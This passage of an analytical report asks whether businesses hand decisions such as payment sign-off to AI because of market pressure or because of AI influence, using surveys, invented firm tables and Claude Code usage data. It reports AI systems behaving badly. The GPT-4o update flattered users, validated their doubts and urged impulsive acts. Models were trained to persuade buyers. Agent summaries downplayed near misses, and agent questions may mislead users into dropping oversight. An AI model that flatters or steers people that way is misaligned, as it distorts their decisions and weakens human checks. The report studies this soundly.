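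The assumption of perfect understanding is also the model's weak point, because a real finance director doesn't know *c* or *w*. She could learn *c* by automating a few payments and measuring what happens, but *w* depends on customers and suppliers who haven't reacted yet.

### Whether adoption follows measured benefit

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. AI was in use at 69% of the firms, but more than 90% of executives reported that it had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee. If firms had adopted AI because they had seen it bring gains, most adopters should be able to point to gains. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI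 to raise productivity by 1.4% on average and cut employment by 0.7%.

This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that measured savings drive adoption. Firms can use AI without delegating to it, and the most common use in the survey, generating text, may not involve handing over any decisions. AI can also be so cheap that even a small benefit justifies buying it. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports from a survey of 734 financial executives that the median American firm with fewer than 500 staff expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026. The kitchen-equipment firm could recover that by saving part of one clerk's time, a gain too small to notice in its sales per employee.

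Gains may also take time to appear. In a survey by Baslandze and colleagues, executives attributed to AI an average gain in output per worker of 1.8% in 2025, but their figures for revenue and staff implied only 0.6%, according to the paper's internet appendix. Baslandze and colleagues favour delay as the explanation. Quality improvements that have yet to raise revenue could account for the difference, but so could wishful thinking, and the survey can't distinguish the two.

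The surveys show that most firms have so far adopted AI for benefits they expect but haven't yet measured. A firm that invests because it expects profits in 2028 is responding to a market cause, even if the profits never come. These findings aren't evidence that AI systems persuaded executives of anything, but they make it important to know where the expectations came from.

### What executives give as their reasons

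Baslandze and colleagues also asked why firms invested in AI, on a scale from 0 (not a motivation) to 4 (extremely important). Improving production efficiency averaged 2.9, while raising labour productivity and improving decision-making each averaged 2.7. Cutting labour costs averaged 2.0 and cutting other costs 1.8. These executives describe AI mainly as a way to get more done, and to a lesser extent as a way to employ fewer people. Among firms that had not invested, 42% called the technology too immature and 36% had privacy concerns, so many held off despite any pressure they felt to invest.

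Tech.co's *Study* gives a very different picture. It surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives and managers, and 58% of the businesses using AI said they had started because of pressure from competitors. But the question was where the pressure to implement AI was coming from, which assumes there was some. An executive could truthfully cite both efficiency and competition, since getting more done is often how a firm keeps up with its rivals. Few people would admit in a central bank's survey that they bought software to impress the board. Stated motives are weak evidence about causes in any case, because people don't always know why they decided something, and a finance director swayed by a chatbot would probably still answer "efficiency".

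### Orders to use AI

Workers often have no say in whether they use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites Shopify, which made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. The paper then follows one mid-sized software company in detail. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers with a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months. Productivity was measured as merged pull requests (proposed code changes that have been accepted) per engineer per month.

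He and colleagues studied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to developers whose use didn't change in the same months. Output barely changed when the order came. It rose by about 12% when developers began using AI and kept rising as they gained experience, and the company came close to its target only in the tenth month. A survey in the third month would have found little benefit, which supports the view that some of the firms reporting no effect are still early in their use of AI.

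The target was for writing code, but much of the delegation happened in reviewing it. Each reviewer's load doubled. Within months of the order, automated review covered more of the code than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat, so the lighter review did no obvious damage in that period.

This is the overload that Aghion and Tirole describe. Management wanted more output, reviewers had no extra hours, and real authority over the code moved towards software. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports interviews with other developers which suggest that a growing volume of changes may push people to adopt AI for review. Overload could also shift authority to software at the kitchen-equipment firm if its orders doubled and it hired no one in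 accounts.

The case is good evidence that commercial pressure can produce delegation nobody specifically asked for, but weaker evidence that the order caused it. Everyone received the email on the same day, so He and colleagues could not separate its direct effect from that of anything else that changed across the company, and they did not try to. They also did not test whether the wording of automated reviews made human reviewers more trusting.

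The order also rested on a belief that AI would bring large gains. As He and colleagues point out, such orders rely on gains that industry leaders promise in public, while the evidence was much more modest and mixed. Nobody had shown that a company could double its output. Controlled experiments had found that developers using AI were 21–56% faster on isolated tasks, but the largest field study of experienced open-source developers had found them 19% slower.

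Some firms under market pressure encourage AI use without requiring it. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a software company whose customers, partners and competitors pressed it to move quickly, although compliance rules required restraint. One employee described the outsiders' attitude as "why don't you guys just give it full speed". Management could neither require AI nor forbid it, so it encouraged staff to experiment within the rules and share what they learned.

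When managers do insist that staff use AI, they may get less reliable information about how well it works. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that workers feel they have to use AI even when it slows them down, and that employees lie about how much it has helped. A finance director whose staff exaggerate will overestimate the savings from automation. Her error would not count as AI-driven influence because people caused it, though it could look the same from outside.

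### Beliefs about rivals

Executives feared being left behind on AI before chatbots could have caused that fear. Vanian (2019) reported a survey by the consulting firm Accenture in which 75% of executives believed they risked going out of business within five years if they didn't use AI at scale. ChatGPT wasn't released until three years later. The fear also seems to have been exaggerated. Six years after the Accenture survey, 31% of the firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used no AI and were still trading, though many of them are smaller than the firms Accenture usually advises.

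Accenture, which sells help with adopting AI, is not the only seller to publish figures of this kind. ITPro's *Microsoft says fear of falling behind is driving an AI arms race* covers Microsoft's research on British firms' worries about keeping up with competitors. Carey (2026), in *CEOs Bullish on AI But Fear They’re Falling Behind, Cisco Research Finds*, covers a study of 2,500 chief executives by Cisco, which makes networking equipment. The Manila Times' *PH firms rush AI spending over fear of falling behind* (2026) draws on an IBM study and reports that Philippine companies are speeding up their spending despite uncertain returns. These surveys may measure the fear accurately, but they also spread it, since an executive who reads that everyone else is worried about falling behind has a new reason to worry.

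The figures don't always show as much as the headlines suggest. According to Tech Observer's *78% of Global CEOs Fear AI Failures Could Cost Them Their Jobs*, 56% of 900 chief executives believed that competitors had a stronger AI strategy than their own. If each was thinking of a typical competitor, about half would be right. The National (2026) reports that the AI company Dataiku commissioned the survey. According to the survey summary it quotes, chief executives now fear being held accountable for AI more than falling behind, which could slow delegation.

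Beliefs about rivals make no difference in the game above, because handing over is best whatever the rival does. Suppose instead that the firm that moves first wins only 2 of business, perhaps because customers are slow to switch, while a firm left behind still loses 5 because its suppliers downgrade it. Moving alone now earns 10 − 3 + 2 = 9, and the other payoffs are unchanged. The best choice now depends on what the firm expects its rival to do. If the rival keeps the sign-off, the firm does better to keep it too (10 against 9), and if the rival hands over, the firm does better to follow (7 against 5).

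Let *p* be the chance, in the finance director's opinion, that the rival will hand over. She expects 10 − 5*p* from keeping the sign-off and 9 − 2*p* from dropping it, so she drops it when

9 − 2p > 10 − 5p, that is, when p > 1/3.

She keeps the sign-off if she thinks the chance is 25% and drops it if she thinks it is 40%. The rival is making the same calculation about her. Two firms that would both prefer to keep the sign-off can therefore both drop it because each has heard that the other is about to, and their decisions make what they heard true.

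Her estimate could rise from 25% to 40% because of a vendor's survey, a trade magazine's article about that survey, a consultant, or a chatbot that had learned from the article and told her that most firms of her size were automating. She would feel the same competitive pressure in each case. Only the chatbot's answer could count as AI-driven influence, and only to the extent that it went beyond the evidence.

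Information of this general kind does affect what firms do. Baslandze and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Menkhoff, which found that telling firms about AI's potential to raise productivity changed their beliefs and increased adoption. Executives can also get such information from AI itself. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, and found that more than two thirds used AI in a typical week, for an hour and a half on average. The survey didn't record whether any of them asked AI what their competitors were doing.

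## How the two causes combine

When a chatbot tells a finance director that most firms of her size are automating, it influences her partly by making her worry about her competitors. If she then stops requiring human sign-off on payments, AI influence and market pressure have both contributed to her decision. Often there is no single answer to how much each contributed, even if we know exactly what every firm would have done under every condition.

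Imagine 100 kitchen-equipment suppliers, and suppose that someone could rerun the same year four times, with and without each cause. In the years without influence the chatbots' advice is accurate, and in the years without pressure a firm has no commercial reason to automate. These invented numbers show how many firms hand over the sign-off:

| Kitchen-equipment suppliers | Accurate advice | Tilted advice |
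|---|---|---|
| **No commercial pressure** | 10 | 20 |
| **Commercial pressure** | 40 | 80 |

With both AI influence and market pressure, 80 firms delegate to AI. Ten would do so with neither, so the two causes together produce 70 extra cases. Without influence, 40 firms would delegate, so removing it prevents 40 of the 70 extra cases, or 57%. Without market pressure, 20 firms would delegate, so removing it prevents 60, or 86%. The two shares add up to 143%.

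The shares attributed to the two causes add up to more than 100% because some firms delegate to AI only when both causes are present. Removing either cause would stop these firms, so they are counted under both. Market pressure gives a director a reason to want automation, and chatbot advice biased toward automation removes her reason to hesitate. She ignores the advice if nothing is pushing her to change, and she may hold back despite the pressure if she understands the fraud risk.

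This is an interaction, in which two causes together have an effect different from the sum of their separate effects. Influence alone adds 10 firms and pressure alone adds 30, but together they add 70, so

interaction = 80 − 20 − 40 + 10 = 30.

Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, discuss a definition of synergism as the existence of cases in which both factors are necessary. The table shows that there are such firms but not exactly how many. If influence alone and pressure alone would move entirely different firms, 30 firms need both. If the 10 that influence alone would move are among the 30 that pressure alone would move, 40 firms need both. (This assumes that neither cause ever puts a firm off.)

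Whether the two causes interact depends on the scale. In ratios they look independent, because tilted advice doubles the number of firms with or without pressure, and pressure quadruples it with or without tilted advice. In counts they interact, because tilted advice adds 10 firms without pressure and 40 with it. The share of growth credited to influence also depends on the scale. Going from 10 firms to 80 takes three doublings, and influence supplies one of them, so it could be credited with a third of the growth. In counts, removing influence would prevent 40 of the 70 extra cases, or 57%.

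### Dividing up the 70 cases

The geneticist Lewontin thought it was a mistake to ask for each cause's share at all. His *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974) compares two ways of building a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. A supplier that would not have delegated without both market pressure and tilted advice is like the second wall.

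Researchers often respond by dividing up the variation instead, asking how much of the difference between firms goes with differences in advice and how much with differences in pressure. Lewontin objects that the result is "local", meaning that it depends on how common each cause is in the population studied. If 90 of every 100 suppliers are under pressure, tilted advice raises delegation by 37 percentage points on average, because it adds 40 points for the firms under pressure and 10 for the rest. If only 10 in 100 are under pressure, the average is 13 points, even though firms in each group respond to advice exactly as before.

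Such an analysis can completely miss a cause that affects everyone. *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) quotes the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. If every supplier were under the same commercial pressure, that pressure would explain none of the differences a survey found between them, although removing it would prevent 60 cases.

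One method does produce shares that add up. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, introduces the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages what each adds. If influence comes first, it adds 10 firms and pressure then adds 60. If pressure comes first, it adds 30 and influence then adds 40. The averages are

influence: (10 + 40)/2 = 25

pressure: (60 + 30)/2 = 45

which together make 70. Influence gets 36% of the extra cases and pressure 64%.

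The calculation gives both orders equal weight, which splits the interaction of 30 in half, but nothing the firms did makes half the correct fraction. The answer also depends on how finely one divides the causes, even though the four numbers in the table stay the same. Suppose commercial pressure consists of competitors' moves and owners' demands, and has an effect only when both are present. Counting them as two causes reduces influence's share from 25 firms to 20. If either is enough to produce the full pressure, influence's share rises to 30 instead.

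Real data have the same problem. *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* covers seven risk factors, including smoking, high blood pressure and diabetes. Their shares, each calculated separately and adjusted for the other factors, sum to 194%. Removing the factors one after another gives shares that sum to 90.3%, but smoking's share is 3.9% in one order and 20.8% in another. Its average over orders is 11.4%. Leaving high blood pressure out of the calculation raises the average share for being 60 or older from 30.9% to 37.4%.

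A list of shares can also add up to about 100% by accident. Krieger describes a 1981 table by Richard Doll and Richard Peto in which the shares of American cancer deaths attributed to tobacco, diet and other causes totalled 97%. Many readers thought this was a complete division of the deaths among the causes. When Peto republished almost the same figures in 1985, the table had a new line giving the total as "200 or more", because one cancer can have several causes. Readers could make the same mistake with a report that attributed 40% of delegation to AI advice and 60% to competition.

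### When either cause is enough

Now imagine 100 furniture wholesalers, who also pay thousands of invoices but respond differently:

| Furniture wholesalers | Accurate advice | Tilted advice |
|---|---|---|
| **No commercial pressure** | 10 | 70 |
| **Commercial pressure** | 75 | 80 |

As before, 10 firms delegate to AI when neither cause is present and 80 when both are. But removing influence alone now prevents only 5 of the 70 extra cases (7%), and removing pressure alone prevents only 10 (14%). These shares add up to 21%, even though removing both causes would prevent all 70 cases.

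Either tilted advice or market pressure would be enough on its own to make at least 55 of the 100 wholesalers delegate to AI, so their decisions are overdetermined. If only one cause is removed, these firms still delegate because of the other. Someone who tested the causes by removing them one at a time could therefore conclude that neither matters much.

The Shapley value attributes 32.5 of the wholesalers' extra cases to influence, compared with 25 of the kitchen-equipment suppliers'. Yet correcting the advice would prevent 5 cases among the wholesalers and 40 among the suppliers. Shapley shares can therefore mislead anyone choosing a safeguard, who needs to know how many cases removing a cause would prevent.

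An observer also cannot distinguish the two trades by what actually happened, because both causes were present in each and 80 firms in each delegated to AI. The trades differ in the other three numbers, which are for hypothetical years.

### Counting the firms that influence contributed to

Even if someone learned that 80 wholesalers hand over with tilted advice and 75 without it, the advice could have contributed to more than 5 of the decisions. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred by a given date without the exposure, from etiologic cases, to which the exposure contributed. An exposure that makes someone ill five years early has contributed to the illness, even if the person would otherwise have fallen ill before the study ended.

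In their example, a group of soldiers is exposed to radiation in a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, six more than would have without the radiation. The radiation may have caused mutations in six men and done nothing to the others. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, so that the six who fell ill in the last five years would otherwise still have been healthy at the end of the period. In that case, the radiation contributed to all 24 cases. Both accounts fit the data perfectly, and a larger study with the same proportions would not help. Choosing between them requires knowing how radiation causes leukemia.

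The same could be true of the wholesalers. Tilted advice may have changed the decisions of five firms and had no effect on the other 75. Or it may have led all 80 to drop the sign-off six months early, so that five of them did so just before the count instead of just after. The advice could therefore have contributed to anywhere from 5 to 80 decisions. To find the number, an investigator would have to learn how individual directors decided, and that would work only if each director knew what she would have done without the advice.

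Counting excess cases also becomes less informative as time passes. Greenland and Robins give the example of Americans born in 1860 who developed rabies. The disease killed all of them, but the excess deaths fall to zero 120 years after infection, because by then they would all have died anyway. Similarly, if every wholesaler is going to automate its payments by 2035, the excess delegation caused by AI influence will be zero by that year, however much earlier it made them automate. When timing matters, Greenland and Robins recommend measuring it directly, for instance in years of life lost. The equivalent here would be months in which payments went out without a person checking them.

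They also consider who should pay when asbestos and smoking jointly cause a lung cancer. The two parties could split the compensation in any proportion. They write that choosing the proportion is "a legal rather than a scientific problem", and at the time courts usually made the party responsible for the asbestos pay in full. Under the Shapley value, each party would pay half.

### How markets produce influence

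This report has so far treated the two causes as separate, but either can also produce the other. Suppose two vendors sell payments agents to 100 customers each. One agent's monthly summaries list every near miss, and 80% of its customers renew each year. The other's summaries are more reassuring, and 90% renew. If neither wins any new customers, after five years the candid vendor has 33 left and the reassuring vendor has 59. The reassuring vendor's share of the customers has risen from half to 64%, though nobody at either company chose to mislead anyone. Customers keep the agents they like, and they can favour accuracy only if they can detect inaccuracy. A director who loses $400,000 to a fraud that the summaries had hinted at will probably switch to the candid vendor, but most directors won't experience a fraud.

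Developers can speed this up by training models on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's ratings determine which answers a model becomes more likely to give. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that this training can make models more sycophantic (more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy), probably because raters favour answers that affirm their views.

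A slight preference can be enough. In a common mathematical description of this training, the odds of one kind of answer over another change by

new odds = old odds × e<sup>d/β</sup>,

where *d* is the difference in reward and β measures how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer over the candid one in 55 of 100 comparisons. The usual way of converting choices to rewards gives *d* = ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, and a model that used to give the agreeable answer half the time now gives it 88% of the time.

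Something like this happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI launched it and began withdrawing it within days.

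Commercial measurements contributed directly to this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By that April, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company. Four employees said that users in the trial preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return daily.

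The episode is good evidence that competing for users can make a model's advice worse without anyone wanting that. It is weaker evidence that the market rewards such a model for long, because complaints from ChatGPT's most vocal users helped to end the episode. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later account also describes an interaction, in which changes that had each looked beneficial individually may have combined to cause the flattery. Estimating what share of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data would therefore raise the same difficulty as estimating what share of delegation comes from AI.

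### Since the GPT-4o episode

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behavioural problems block a release. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less sycophantic. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in PCWPlus' Hungarian press article *Egy korszak véget ér* (2026), sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% for free users and 75% for subscribers.

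Some users found the new model cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had reduced the problem but still had commercial reasons to tolerate it.

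It is doubtful that those reasons push sycophancy ever higher. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the models more and were more willing to use them again, which gives developers little incentive to reduce sycophancy. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people did not want more sycophancy than ordinary models already supply. Participants rated a chatbot instructed to be extra sycophantic as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. The researchers also sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but the imbalance had shown no significant trend since 2024.

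The two results on users' preferences are compatible if people like some validation but not too much. Competition would then keep models moderately sycophantic without making them steadily more so. The evidence on the trend is mixed. Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), a Russian press report, describes a Stanford study that retested 50 known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half the quirks had practically vanished, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown stronger. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that studies use "sycophancy" for different behaviours, and that most tests reach models through programming interfaces, while companies commonly tune their consumer chat products for warmth. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 models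 used programming interfaces, so it could miss some of the sycophancy a finance director meets in a chat window.

Sycophancy is also different from a pro-AI tilt. A sycophantic chatbot tells a director who wants to keep the sign-off that she is right to be careful. It would favour delegation mainly among people who already lean that way, and commercial pressure is one of the things that makes them lean. This would produce an interaction like the one among the kitchen-equipment suppliers, where tilted advice moves 10 firms without pressure and 40 with it. (It assumes that agreeable advice strengthens people's leanings, which Conlon and Schwardmann's own trial gives reason to doubt.)

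Markets can also increase delegation more directly, through models trained to sell. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that models trained to write product descriptions that appealed to simulated customers also became better at getting real people to buy. The vendor of a payments agent could therefore use thousands of simulated finance directors to train a model to persuade real ones to let the agent release payments automatically.

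### How influence produces market pressure

A few persuaded firms can put pressure on all the others. Take 100 firms that supply bakeries. Ten of them will drop the sign-off whatever happens, and tilted advice from chatbots persuades five more. Another 30 will follow once they see that 15 firms have moved, because they fear slower deliveries, and 35 more cautious firms will follow once 40 have. The remaining 20 never will. The numbers then run

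10 + 5 = 15, then 15 + 30 = 45, then 45 + 35 = 80.

With accurate advice, the number stays at 10, because no other firm's threshold is met. The chatbots persuaded only five firms, but this led to 70 extra cases. If firms ignored their competitors, only 15 would move, so removing competitive pressure would prevent 65 of the extra cases. Influence therefore accounts for 100% of the extra cases and competition for 93%.

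If an investigator interviewed the 70 directors, 65 would correctly say that they followed their competitors. A survey that asks firms where the pressure to adopt AI came from, as Tech.co's did, can't detect what prompted the firms' competitors to adopt it. Misleading AI advice may have influenced those competitors first, but firms' reports of reacting to rivals don't show that it did.

The timing of a correction also affects what it can achieve. If developers fix the chatbots before the five firms act, they prevent all 70 extra cases. If developers fix the chatbots a year later and the five persuaded firms bring back the sign-off, 75 firms are still without one. That is more than enough to keep the followers from bringing it back, so the correction reverses only five cases.

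### The first cause and the last

Whether the growth looks market-driven or AI-driven depends on how far back its causes are traced, and the facts don't determine where to stop. For most of the bakery suppliers, the last thing to change before the decision was a competitor's behaviour, which makes the growth look market-driven. One step earlier, five firms received tilted advice from a chatbot, which makes it look AI-driven. The advice may have been tilted because a developer was competing for users and trained its chatbot on their approval. In that case the growth looks market-driven again, though in the market for chatbots rather than bakery supplies.

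The last cause is the most relevant to what would change a particular director's mind. The earlier causes matter more for preventing the next wave of delegation in another trade, because it may be too late to correct the advice once competitors are reacting to each other.

Describing the whole path, in which one cause acts through the other, avoids having to choose between them. Epidemiologists do this when smoking raises blood pressure and high blood pressure then causes heart disease. The *graphPAF vignette*, a guide to a statistics package, explains how to estimate the amount of heart disease that arises through that path rather than through smoking's other effects. Among the bakery suppliers, tilted advice led to five cases directly and 65 through competitors. Those figures do add up to 70, because they count the routes by which one cause acted instead of dividing the credit between two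 causes.

Even the claim that influence came first depends on what else might have started the same chain. Any five firms could have started it by dropping the sign-off, and a price cut or a persuasive speaker at a trade fair could have led them to do so. Suppose the vendor was going to cut its prices six months later, and this would have set off the same sequence. By the following year, 80 firms would have dropped the sign-off with or without the chatbots' advice, so the number of excess cases would be zero. The advice would still have caused 70 firms to lose six months of human checks each, or 35 years in all.

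## Why the missing comparison is hard to observe

Nobody can observe the same firms in the same year without AI influence. Some real records are very detailed, and enough detail might make up for the missing comparison. One of the most detailed comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Until August 2026, it asked most users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. Its logs therefore record many people deciding how much to delegate, much as the kitchen-equipment firm is deciding about its payments.

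### The Claude Code record

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users, with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.)

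The median turn length stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

At least eight explanations could account for some or all of this, and each predicts something that an investigator could in principle check.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How it fares |
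|---|---|---|
| Better models | The longest turns jump when a new model comes out | Weakened as the only cause |
| Learned trust | The same person approves fewer actions by hand as good results accumulate, and more after a bad one | Plausible but untested |
| Cautious users leaving | The people who stay don't change | Untested |
| Changed tasks | Little changes within any one kind of task | Tasks did change, with unknown effect |
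| Tiredness with prompts | People look less carefully the more prompts they have seen | Some support |
| Output gains | People switch off approvals because they get more done without them | Output is higher, but users chose to switch |
| Vendor design | Delegation changes suddenly when settings or defaults do | Certain to matter after August 2026 |
| The agent's own conduct | Reassuring messages lead to more automatic approval, even when the work is no better | No evidence either way |

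The record counts most strongly against the idea that better models explain all of the growth in delegation. If people delegated more only because the model had improved, the longest turns should have jumped in length with each release, but they rose smoothly. Better models could still have a slower effect, since people may need weeks to discover what a new model can do. The smooth pattern also may not have lasted. The longest turns got shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, and the newsletter Latent Space noted that they rebounded with the release of a new model, Opus 4.6.

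The published figures do not rule out that cautious users left. The chart of automatic approval shows the average for everyone who had reached a given number of sessions, and people who reach 750 are unusual. It covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

Suppose 1,000 people start using the agent. The 700 cautious ones let it run without approval in 8% of their sessions and the 300 enthusiasts in 48%, so the overall average is 20%. If 35 of the cautious users and 200 of the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the average among those left is 42%, although nobody has changed their habits. Following the same people over time would show whether their habits had changed. But their later sessions would also have used newer models, so we still couldn't tell whether a change came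 from experience or from better software.

The kind of work people gave to agents also changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Over those months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%, and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. Someone may let an agent draft a report unsupervised but still want to check every change it makes to a customer database. Automatic approval could therefore rise because people were writing more reports, even if no one trusted the agent more.

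Such differences in circumstances can be large. In that study, each prompt from a user rated as an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41%, whereas the unadjusted increase from five actions to 12 is 140%. Much of the gap between novices and experts therefore came from when they used the agent and what they used it for.

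Tiredness with prompts has better support. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. The 97% alone is ambiguous, because most of the commands may be harmless. An experiment with paid testers gives stronger evidence. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, although those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

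The rise in interruptions counts against the bleakest version of this explanation, that experienced users have stopped watching altogether. But it is weak evidence that they are watching closely, because users who turn off step-by-step approvals can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step and have to interrupt it instead. Interruptions also don't always correct mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

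People may also delegate to AI because it raises their output. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who let an automated check replace their approvals submit about 25% more pull requests. If switching caused the difference, they have a good commercial reason to delegate. But the difference may instead exist because the busiest developers switched first.

The record contains very little evidence about the agent's own conduct, the explanation that corresponds to AI-driven influence. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. A user may start letting an agent run unsupervised because its sensible questions suggest that it knows its limits. That impression is accurate if the agent stops when it should. But if it asks about trivial choices and goes ahead with dangerous ones, its questions are misleading, and any delegation they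 cause counts as influence. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Finding out whether this affects delegation would require comparing users who saw different messages from equally good agents, and the published figures contain no such comparison.

### A new default

Vendor design shaped the record from the start. The agent asked for approval unless users turned this off, so part of the rise in delegation with experience may reflect people finding the setting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability.

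Anthropic made a decision of this kind on 14 August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. People who had never chosen a setting moved to auto mode without doing anything. Those who had chosen one might be asked once whether to switch, and defaults fixed by an administrator did not change. Large companies' accounts were due to follow. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for new sessions in most of its Claude apps.

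A new default raises measured delegation without any new decision by users. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 250 already let the agent run without their approval, 150 have deliberately chosen to approve each action, and 600 have never touched the setting. When the default changes to running without approval, the number of users who let the agent run that way rises from 250 to 850. A monthly chart of delegation would show its steepest rise that month, and an investigator who didn't know about the new default might look for an explanation in users' trust. Users' later choices are also hard to interpret, because some of the 600 will notice the change and welcome it while others won't notice, and the log looks the same for both.

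The delegation is real, but a vendor's product decision caused it, so it counts as market-driven growth, even though Anthropic gave safety as one of its reasons. It is not evidence that the agent's messages or its work convinced users.

How much control moved in August is less clear. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of sessions began with permission checks switched off. Many people who still approved some actions by hand were therefore already letting most actions run without approval. The new default may even have added a check for some of them, since auto mode ignores the broadest rules.

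### Finding firms to compare

AI advice reaches nearly every firm, at least indirectly, so comparing firms that get it with firms that don't can understate its effect. A finance director who has never opened a chatbot may hire a consultant who uses one every day, or react to a competitor that took a chatbot's advice. Suppose that 35 firms in 100 would drop the sign-off if given accurate information, and that 50 in 100 do so after tilted advice. If the tilted advice also reaches the firms without direct advice and raises their figure to 43, the comparison shows an effect of 7 firms in 100 instead of 15. Firms from 2019 wouldn't make a better comparison group, because they had no similar agent to hand their payments to.

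Firms that avoid AI would be a poor comparison even if the advice never reached them, because their finance directors are probably less keen on automation to begin with. An investigator can adjust for size, trade and past spending on software, but much less easily for a director's taste for new technology.

Progress in AI also makes the comparison harder, because a more capable model is likely to be both more useful and more persuasive. When the vendor installs a new model, the agent makes fewer mistakes with invoices and probably also writes more convincing monthly summaries. If 20 more firms in 100 then drop the sign-off, the new model may have caused all 20 to do so, but the count doesn't show how many responded to the better work and how many to the more convincing summaries. Comparing firms with the same error rate would help, provided that somebody had measured the errors without relying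 on the agent's reports. That requires an audit, which would bring back some of the invoice checking that firms bought the agent to avoid.

### Firms that resemble each other

The market explanation often relies on the fact that firms automate soon after their competitors. But similar firms would automate at about the same time even if they ignored each other, and overlooking their similarity can cause a very large error in estimates of competitive pressure.

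Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, studied 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messaging service after the July 2007 launch of its mobile app, Yahoo! Go. The app seemed to spread from friend to friend. Five months after launch, the share of adopters among an adopter's contacts was five times as high as among a non-adopter's. Friends were also two to six times as likely to adopt within two days of each other as they would have been with random timing.

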